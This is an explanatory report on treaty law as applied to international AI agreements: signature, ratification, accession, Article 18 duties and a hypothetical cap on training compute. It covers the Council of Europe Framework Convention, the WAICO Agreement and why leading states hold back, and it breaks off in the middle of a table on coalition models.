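# How States Join International AI Agreements: Signature, Ratification, Accession and the Problem of States That Stay Out

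## How a state becomes bound by a treaty

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) binds only the states that consent to it. Most states consent in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the government later ratifies it. A state that did not sign can usually join later in a single step, called accession. These procedures apply to treaties on any subject, and governments have only recently begun to use them for AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In July 2026 a group of states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

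Some researchers want a restrictive agreement, one that limits what its parties may develop or do with AI, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. Such an agreement would achieve little without the United States, China and the other states that host leading developers, and each has reason to stay out while its rivals remain unrestricted. A holdout is a state whose participation matters but which has not joined. The legal steps open to holdouts and all other states come mainly from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

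### Treaties and political declarations

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. The International Law Commission, the body of UN jurists that prepared the Convention, found formal agreements with names such as "declaration", "charter" and "pact". In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), it reported no systematic link between an agreement's name and its kind. The Commission also considered adding to the definition an intention to create legal obligations, but decided that the words "governed by international law" already covered intention, so far as it was relevant.

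The declarations of the AI summits fall outside this definition. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. The governments affirmed shared concerns and resolved to cooperate, but they included no article on ratification, set no date for the text to take effect and named no depositary (the state or organisation that keeps a treaty and receives the documents by which states join it). A government that ignores such a declaration breaks a political promise, and others may protest, but they have no legal claim against it. States can also stay out without taking any formal step, as the United States and the United Kingdom did when they did not endorse the Paris summit's statement in February 2025.

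Once a treaty is in force for a state, the other parties have a legal claim to that state's compliance. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires each party to perform the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify not performing it.

### The steps from text to obligation

Negotiators first adopt the text, which settles its wording. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless the same majority chooses another rule. A conference could therefore adopt an AI treaty over the objection of the United States or China. Adoption would not oblige the objecting state, or any other, to perform the treaty. Only the clauses needed for states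 to join, such as those on signature, ratification and the depositary's functions, take effect at adoption.

A person who negotiates, signs or consents to a treaty for a state usually needs full powers, a document in which the state names that person as its representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need full powers (Article 7). A delegate accredited to a conference can adopt the text there without them, but this exemption does not cover signing. A technology minister, who is likely to be the one signing an AI agreement, would also need full powers unless the states concerned had shown that they would do without them. A signature made without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

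States can agree that signature alone will bind them (Article 12), but most large multilateral treaties make signature subject to ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this kind of signature as a means of authenticating the text and a sign that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process. Such a signature entitles the state to ratify but does not oblige it to. This was not yet settled in the nineteenth century, when American diplomats had to explain more than once to European governments that a US signature did not promise ratification.

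The next step is national approval, the domestic procedure, often a parliamentary vote, that a government must complete before it can commit the state. Newspapers and many constitutions say that a parliament "ratifies" a treaty. The International Law Commission encountered this confusing usage in the 1960s and defined ratification strictly as an international act. Under domestic law, a parliament's vote permits the government to proceed, but the state consents only when the government delivers an instrument of ratification, a formal document declaring that consent, to the other states or to the depositary. A government that has won its vote may still wait years to deliver the instrument, or never deliver it. Some treaties call this international act "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal result.

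For a treaty with many members, a state nearly always delivers its instrument by depositing it with the depositary (Article 16). In the Commission's view, the deposit alone creates the legal tie immediately, even if the depositary has not yet told anyone. A state can therefore have a new treaty partner some days before it learns of the deposit.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have consented to it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the negotiating states set the date and conditions. If they don't, the treaty enters into force only once all of them have consented, so any one of them could block it. Most multilateral treaties avoid this with a minimum participation clause, which delays entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have consented. A state that consents after the treaty has entered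 into force is bound from the day it consents, unless the treaty sets a different date.

The whole sequence can take a long time. The United Kingdom deposited its instrument of ratification for the Vienna Convention in June 1971, but the Convention entered into force only in January 1980 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took twelve years from adoption to enter into force (Rydberg, *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, 2024), and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty was still not in force after 28 years. Even a state that favours a treaty can be slow to ratify it. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988. AI capabilities change within months, so delays this long could leave a restrictive agreement regulating systems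 that developers had long since replaced.

### Accession

A state that has signed a treaty becomes bound by ratifying it, and a state that has not signed can accede to it with the same legal effect. Accession combines signature and ratification in one step, so a government has to finish national approval before it sends anything to the depositary. Some governments have tried to keep the two steps separate by depositing an accession "subject to ratification". The UN Secretary-General, who is depositary for many multilateral treaties, treated such a document only as notice of an intention to join and did not notify the other states of it. The International Law Commission endorsed this practice.

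Most treaties are open for signature only for a fixed time. A state that missed that period, or that the founders did not invite to sign, can join only by accession. It then depends on what the founders wrote or later agree to, because Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits accession when the treaty provides for it, when the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or when all the parties consent to it afterwards.

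International law gives states no general right to join a treaty. The International Law Commission's 1962 draft would have opened treaties of general interest to "every State" unless the treaty provided otherwise, but the Commission dropped the rule because governments and its own members disagreed deeply about it. The founders of an AI agreement can therefore leave a rival out. If the agreement does not provide for accession, a state that wants to join later needs the consent of every party, so any one of them can block it.

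A state can accede to a treaty before the treaty enters into force. The Commission found that practically all modern accession clauses allow this, although some older writers thought a state had to wait. Many treaties count early accessions towards the number they need to enter into force. A state must accept the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other states let it choose parts, or it can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone.

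### Who owes what

The Framework Convention shows that many states can sign a treaty without consenting to be bound by it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, in May 2026. The treaty was not in force and therefore had no parties.

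| Term | What the state has done | What it owes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Signed the treaty, whether or not it has ratified | Before ratification, only the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose; once a party, full performance | United States, Framework Convention |
| Non-signatory | Not signed | Nothing under the treaty unless it accedes | China, Framework Convention |
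| Party | Ratified or acceded to a treaty that is in force | Full performance in good faith | United Kingdom, Vienna Convention |
| Non-party | Never consented, or consented to a treaty not yet in force | No performance; if it signed or consented, the duty not to defeat the object and purpose | United States, Vienna Convention |

The categories overlap because signing a treaty and consenting to be bound by it are separate questions. The People's Republic of China never signed the Vienna Convention but is a party to it by accession, while the United States signed it and is not a party. The word "party" also has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. Under the Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force is a "contracting State", and it becomes a party when the treaty enters into force.

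### The duty of a state that has signed

Article 18 requires only that a signatory that has not ratified refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified or acceded before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. Without this rule, a state could benefit from other signatories' restraint after signing and use the months before ratification to make its own promise worthless.

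A state can end the duty by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty. The best-known case concerns the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The Clinton administration signed it on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state in the Bush administration, wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that the United States did not intend to become a party. The US State Department's *International Criminal Court* (2002) reproduces the letter, in which Bolton adds that the country therefore "has no legal obligations arising from its signature". He asked for the depositary's status lists to reflect this. A UN spokesman said Annan would circulate the notice to all the states concerned, according to UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002).

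Many people called this "unsigning" and some thought it improper. Bradley (2002), in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty*, judged it consistent with international law because no rule obliges a signatory to ratify and Article 18 allows it to change its mind. In practice, the letter also meant that if the Court later asked for help and Washington refused, nobody could argue that the refusal breached a signatory's duty.

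Article 18 prescribes no form for such an announcement, and governments have improvised. When the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to some of the other signatories, including China and Russia, and assured them that the United States would respect its obligations as a signatory. Rydberg doubts that this ended the duty. In 2002, after the United States had left a treaty on missile defence, Russia used a public statement to release itself from START II, a separate nuclear arms treaty between the two countries. At the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention, the French delegation suggested that a state could show its intention most plainly by defeating the treaty's purpose. Critics replied that this would make the rule meaningless. Rydberg concludes that a state needs some formality and a public channel, preferably a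 notice to the depositary. A signatory that defeats the treaty's purpose before announcing its intention may therefore already have broken the rule.

### What a signed cap on AI training would forbid

Suppose a state has signed a treaty that forbids training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, but its parliament has not yet voted on ratification. Lawyers have never settled what it means to "defeat" a treaty, so it is unclear whether a training run above the cap would breach Article 18. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, count the article among the most opaque in the Convention because it specifies neither its limits nor the consequences of a breach.

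On a narrow reading of the duty, most training could continue. In 2007, Bradley's *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* argued from the drafting history that the duty prohibits only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. A state can stop a training run on the day it ratifies, so the run would rarely affect its ability to comply. The finished model poses a harder problem because its developer can copy it or release it to the public, and later ratification would not undo that. If the other signatories wanted the cap to prevent such a model from existing, the run has permanently deprived them of that benefit. The drafters' standard examples also involve irreversible acts. Hersch Lauterpacht, an early rapporteur of the International Law Commission, imagined a state that promises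 to cede territory and then, before ratifying, disposes of the public property that should have passed with it.

In *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty*, Jonas and Saunders understand the rule as a way to preserve the status quo at signature while legislatures review the text. Applied to a cap, this reading would let developers keep training at the scale they had already reached and rule out a large jump beyond it. But the status quo in AI is rapid growth, so a government could claim that its developers were only keeping to their usual pace.

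A stricter view has support from arms control. Rydberg cites an argument that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on developing and producing the weapons, before it entered into force. By analogy, the cap itself would apply from signature. An American research group that drafted treaty rules in 1935 gave a similar example, in which a state promises not to fortify a frontier post but defeats the treaty by building the fortifications while ratification is pending. Building a data centre for runs above the cap looks much like building those fortifications. Rydberg generally reads Article 18 less strictly, as setting a high threshold and not requiring a signatory to comply with individual provisions, though violating a core provision may be grave enough to meet that threshold.

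Klabbers, in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, observes that the duty has traditionally worked well for contract-like treaties and poorly for those that set general norms. A treaty in which a few AI powers each accept limits in return for the others doing the same resembles a contract, because a state that exceeds its limits directly harms the others. A cap in a worldwide convention with a hundred members, most of them without a large AI developer, looks more like a general norm.

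Two further difficulties are particular to AI. Article 18 restrains the acts of a state, but companies conduct most of the largest training runs, and a government could deny that failing to stop one is an act of its own. The figure for the cap may also not be settled when states sign. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample treaty to restrict AI, offers numerical thresholds but describes them as guesses that need further study, and suggests that such details might be set outside the treaty itself. Until the figure is set, a signatory could hardly defeat the cap except with a run so large that any plausible figure would prohibit it.

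The conduct most likely to breach the duty is therefore a deliberate training run, by the state or with its active support, that produces the kind of system the treaty exists to prevent. A modest overrun by a private company probably would not be a breach. Even the clearest case would be without precedent, since, by Rydberg's account, courts and tribunals have never found a violation of Article 18. The Commission's 1966 draft would have imposed the duty from the moment states agreed to negotiate, but the final text starts it only at signature, so a government can discuss a cap while its developers hurry to finish their largest runs. Negotiators who want earlier or more certain restraint have to agree on it explicitly, for instance in a separate standstill agreement or by applying the cap provisionally.

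### Which AI states accept the Vienna Convention

lagen.nu's *Wienkonventionen om traktaträtten (VCLT)* (1969), an entry in a Swedish legal database, gives the number of parties to the Vienna Convention as 119. China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Canada and Russia are among them. France and India never signed. The European Union cannot join, because the Convention is open only to states, but where the Union takes part in a treaty alongside states, Article 3 keeps the Convention's rules in place among the states themselves.

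The United States signed the Vienna Convention in April 1970 but has never ratified it. President Nixon sent it to the Senate in November 1971, and the Senate has not given its consent. In a report that accompanied the Convention, printed in the US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), the secretary of state said it was generally recognised as the "authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice", although it was not yet in force. The United States instead relies on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they follow them as law. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that "many of the provisions" of the Convention reflect custom. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, goes a little further and writes that the country generally recognises the whole Convention as an authoritative restatement.

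The difference between "many" and "all" should rarely matter for the rules on signature, ratification and accession, since an AI treaty would set out its own procedure and the United States would accept it by joining. Article 18 is less certain, because it applies before a state has consented to be bound. Rydberg regards it as custom that binds every state, and the secretary of state's report of 1971 described the rule as widely recognised in customary law. But Bradley knew of no express American acceptance in 2002 and thought that Bolton's letter might have been only a precaution. American conduct since 1999 points towards acceptance. Albright promised to respect a signatory's obligations, Bolton took care to end them, and in 2019 the Trump administration sent the UN a letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in nearly the same words as Bolton's. Other governments could cite that record if the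 United States signed a cap on AI training and then ignored it, but they would still have to show what the signature had forbidden.

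## The AI agreements now open and how an outside state can join them

Two multilateral agreements specifically on AI were open to new members in late 2026, and neither caps training. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention has published rules on who may sign, who must wait for an invitation and when the treaty takes effect. The agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (the WAICO Agreement) received more signatures in four months than the Framework Convention did in two years, but the official announcements do not include its rules on joining.

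### Who may sign the Framework Convention

Article 30 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) allows signature by the Council's 46 member states, the European Union, and the 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay). That makes 58 possible signatories. The article sets no closing date, so any of them can still sign, even after the treaty has entered into force. Uruguay signed a year after the treaty opened for signature, and Albania signed in June 2026.

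A signatory ratifies by depositing its instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and needs only to ratify, which no other state can block. Australia took part in the drafting but had not signed by October 2026. To join, it would have to sign and then ratify, because Article 31 reserves accession for non-members that took no part in the drafting.

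States that join must accept nearly the whole text, because Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states. A federal government can use it to limit its obligations to what its constitution lets it impose on its states or provinces, but the treaty still applies in full to the central government. The United States, Canada and India could all use the reservation, but no signatory had done so by October 2026.

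A joining state has more freedom in how it covers private companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, each party must declare, when it signs or when it deposits its instrument, whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database lists the declarations made so far. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. A state can change its declaration at any time.

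### Five ratifications, three of them from member states

As of 23 October 2026, the 21 signatories were fifteen Council of Europe member states, five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, which it did on 15 May.

Article 30 delays entry into force until five signatories have consented, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five because the EU is a signatory, but not towards the three because the EU itself is not a member of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation to which all 27 EU countries belong. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom all ratified, the total would reach five, but the treaty would still not enter into force because only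 the United Kingdom is a member state.

No EU country has signed the Convention for itself, probably because of EU law. Article 30 would allow France or Germany to sign as members of the Council of Europe, but the EU's founding treaties give the Union exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules, and the AI Act already contains common rules on this subject. The proposed decision on EU membership, which EU Monitor reproduces, provides that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. That wording does not forbid a national signature, but it leaves little for a national government to implement. The EU has also declared that, within its powers, the Convention will apply wherever the EU treaties apply, so once in force it should cover developers in Paris or Berlin without a French or German signature.

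This arrangement makes the threshold harder to meet. If the 27 EU countries rely on the EU's single ratification instead of ratifying individually, the three required Council of Europe member states have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of these have signed, but none has ratified. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

Several websites report that the Convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France. According to its change log, editors entered recent signatures and the EU's ratification between four days and a month after the event. That delay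 could explain a missing ratification from the previous few weeks, but not three from the summer of 2025.

The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification comes on 10 March 2027, and at least three of the five are from member states, the waiting period ends on 10 June and the treaty enters into force on 1 July. Any other date in March would give the same result, but a deposit on 1 April would move entry into force to 1 August. Each signatory that ratifies after the fifth has its own waiting period. If Japan deposited its instrument on 20 May 2027, it would be bound from 1 September, two months after the first five.

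### What China or India would have to do

China and India did not take part in the drafting and are not members of the Council of Europe, so neither can sign. South Korea is in the same position, and so is Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022. For these states Article 31 provides accession by invitation only. China or India would have to go through the following steps:

1. **Wait for entry into force.** The Council of Europe can invite outside states only after the treaty is in force. Unlike most modern treaties, this one therefore gives an outsider no way to help bring it into force by acceding early.
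2. **Seek an invitation.** Article 31 sets out no application procedure. The power to invite belongs to the Committee of Ministers, in which each member state's foreign minister or a deputy has a seat, so an interested government would have to persuade its members to act.
3. **Win the consent of every party.** The Committee must consult all the parties and obtain their unanimous agreement. This includes the EU and any non-member that has ratified.
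4. **Win a vote in the Committee.** The Council's Statute requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the representatives, which means at least 24 of the 46. In addition, the representatives of states that are parties to the treaty must vote for the invitation unanimously.
5. **Complete national approval.** As with any accession, this has to come before the government sends anything to the depositary.
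6. **Prepare the declarations.** The state must declare how it will deal with private companies. It may also specify the territories to which the treaty will apply, and India, as a federal state, could make the federal reservation.
7. **Deposit the instrument of accession** with the Secretary General.
8. **Wait again.** The treaty binds the new party from the first day of the month after three months have passed.

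In the earlier example, the Committee could not invite India before 1 July 2027. If it invited India in December 2027 and India deposited its instrument of accession on 20 May 2028, India would become a party on 1 September 2028.

The third and fourth steps are likely to be the hardest. Every party can veto any new invitation, so the number of possible objectors grows as more states ratify. An outside state would face the fewest vetoes just after entry into force, when there might be only five parties. If the United States ratified before China sought an invitation, it could block the invitation without giving a reason. France and Germany would vote in the Committee as member states but would have no individual veto unless they became parties. They could still try to influence the position the EU takes as a party.

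A party objecting to an invitation to China could cite the treaty's preamble, which favours extending cooperation to states "that share the same values" and opposes the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship. But Article 25 encourages parties to help outside states comply with the treaty and join it. These passages do not decide the matter, because Article 31 contains no test that would give a candidate a right to join if it passed.

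A non-member that joined would have fewer powers than a European party. It would sit in the Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss how the treaty works, and would have to help fund the Conference. It would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which invites further states to join and approves amendments. The Conference could also restrict the state's participation if the Committee broke off relations with it over serious human rights violations.

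### The WAICO Agreement

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to create it for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 29 states signed in all, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia were among the first signatories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

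Eight more states signed two weeks later. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam, and ambassadors to China signed for the other five. A government that had missed the ceremony could therefore sign later with very little effort, though its diplomat would normally have needed full powers.

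These late signatories seem to have lost nothing by waiting. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who counted 38 "founding members" on 9 November. Only 29 states signed at the ceremony, so China evidently gives the same title to those that signed later. The July announcements account for only 37 of the 38.

Signature does not appear to bind the signatories, because the two most prominent ones have since taken further steps. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Guo said that China had been the first to approve the agreement, but his word for "approve", *pizhun*, can mean either parliamentary approval or international ratification. The Standing Committee's decision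 is national approval. Neither the decision nor Guo's statement mentions the deposit of an instrument, so they do not establish that China has consented internationally.

Russia followed on 18 November, publishing a government resolution, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, that accepts the agreement. The resolution instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government (Kazakov 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). This suggests that China is the depositary, although Kazakov does not call it one, and that Russia's consent takes effect through the notice to Beijing rather than the resolution alone. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) uses *pizhun* in its headline but the Chinese word for "accept" when it quotes the resolution, so readers who go by the headline could easily count Russia as having ratified before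 it had notified anyone.

The official accounts do not reproduce the agreement's clauses on ratification, accession or entry into force, so they do not show how many states must consent before the organisation legally exists, or whether China must be one of them. On 9 November Guo still described the organisation as in preparation.

How an outside state such as the United States or India could join depends on clauses that the announcements do not describe. If the agreement is still open for signature, the state could sign and then ratify, as the July latecomers can. If the signature period has closed, the state would need an accession clause, and many organisations admit later members only after a vote of the existing ones. If the agreement has no provision for later members, the default rule in Article 15 of the Vienna Convention would require the consent of every party. Guo said China welcomes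 more countries and hopes they will join. His statement makes a Chinese objection unlikely for most applicants, but it does not give any state a right to join or commit the other members to accepting an applicant.

A state can join both agreements. Georgia signed the Framework Convention on its opening day in 2024 and the WAICO Agreement in July 2026. Article 27 of the Framework Convention lets parties that have another agreement on the same matters continue to apply it among themselves, if they do so in a way that is consistent with the Convention's object and purpose. Serbia has signed only the WAICO Agreement but, as a member of the Council of Europe, could sign the Convention at any time.

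### Where the leading AI states stand

The United States has signed only one of the two agreements, and China has signed only the other. In the table, "not named" means that the state does not appear as a signatory in the announcements and press reports of the WAICO signings. An Asian state marked "not named" may still have signed, because the reports give a total for Asia without naming every country.

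| State | Framework Convention (October 2026) | Next step towards the Framework Convention | WAICO Agreement (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed September 2024, not ratified | Ratify | Not named |
| China | Not signed | Wait for entry into force, then obtain an invitation | Signed July 2026; national approval given in November |
| United Kingdom | Signed September 2024, not ratified | Ratify | Not named |
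| France and Germany | Not signed separately; the EU has ratified | None needed for matters within the EU's powers | Not named |
| Japan | Signed February 2025, not ratified | Ratify | Not named |
| Canada | Signed February 2025, not ratified | Ratify | Not named |
| Israel | Signed September 2024, not ratified | Ratify | Not named |
| South Korea | Not signed | Wait for entry into force, then obtain an invitation | Not named |
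| India | Not signed | Wait for entry into force, then obtain an invitation | Not named |
| Russia | Not signed | Wait for entry into force, then obtain an invitation | Signed July 2026; government resolution to accept in November |

### How little either agreement restricts AI development

Even if every state in the table joined both agreements, developers there could go on training larger models. Article 3 of the Framework Convention excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", so training a model with ten times the computing power of any earlier one would fall outside the treaty. The exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a trial on members of the public, but it would not cover training. Article 3 doesn't define "made available", so it is unclear whether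 the treaty covers a powerful model that only the developer's own staff use.

Two further exclusions remove much of the activity that worries rival governments from the treaty's scope. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in other forums.

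Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it may choose another measure instead. The clause sets no limit on how capable a system may be. The article also calls for testing before first use, but only "where appropriate".

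The WAICO Agreement seems to restrict even less. The official descriptions say that AI should be safe, but they mention no limits on training, no inspections and no duty to stop a dangerous project. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South, and RCC lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. An organisation with those aims would tend to spread AI development to more countries.

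Governments could try to add a cap to the Framework Convention later, but under Article 28 the Committee of Ministers would have to approve the amendment, and it would enter into force only after every party had accepted it. Any state that joined in the meantime, including a reluctant AI power, could therefore block the cap by refusing to accept it. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and a separate treaty of that kind could bind willing states without the consent of the others.

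## Why leading AI states hold back when others have not joined

The governments that would have to accept a cap on AI training have mostly rejected the idea or spoken of cooperation in general terms. A state that stops while its rivals continue loses the benefits of further training and may also fall behind. Economists and AI researchers have built simple models of this choice, in which the remedy depends on whether a state would still want to race once its rivals had stopped.

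### What governments have said about binding limits

The United States has rejected international limits on AI most openly. When the UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, its members disagreed about whether to govern the technology centrally or through national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI and told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he called existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, an "ideological fixation".

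Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Yet the United States endorsed that summit's declaration, after refusing to endorse the one in Paris a year earlier. Brookings (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump described AI as "almost completely good" with some "bad elements" that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the adjective as "globalist"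 instead of "robust", which would mean he was objecting to international rules in particular. Under either wording, a treaty cap on training would be unacceptable to the United States.

China speaks in favour of international rules but has not said what they should forbid. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the White House in September he said that governments had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets this remark as some openness to setting boundaries. In these statements Xi did not name any limit on training or any system that China would agree not to build. At APEC he also urged wider adoption of AI and called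 it an engine of growth.

The United Kingdom objected to the Paris declaration for different reasons. A government spokesperson said in February 2025 that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. That objection is compatible with supporting a stronger agreement, but the United Kingdom did not propose one in Paris.

The EU already has binding rules. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries such risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). Crossing this threshold triggers duties but does not prohibit training. In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented Europe as a contender and said the AI race was far from over.

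India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting a US–China race (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). But India could reject that race because it wants more countries to develop AI, a motive that would not lead it to support a cap.

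The preference for voluntary commitments extends well beyond the United States. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the international commitments states have negotiated on AI as soft law, meaning standards that do not legally bind them.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Their officials held a first dialogue on the subject in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced further exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements.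 The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The name does not mean that the governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence, which researchers define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

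The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced its most specific result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this commitment. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military use and says only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, so the commitment rests on Bessent's description. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

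### Why a coalition stops growing

No court can force a state to join a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements self-interest alone would lead states to keep. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His model concerns pollution, but it applies to any restraint that burdens the state that adopts it and benefits all states.

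In a simplified version with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone has a net loss of 1.5, so without an agreement no state acts and all get 0. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

Now suppose some states form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. If there are two members, they gain a combined 2 each time one holds back, which is less than that member gives up, so neither does. If there are three, they gain a combined 3, which is more than that member gives up, so all three hold back and each ends up with 0.5.

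| States in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
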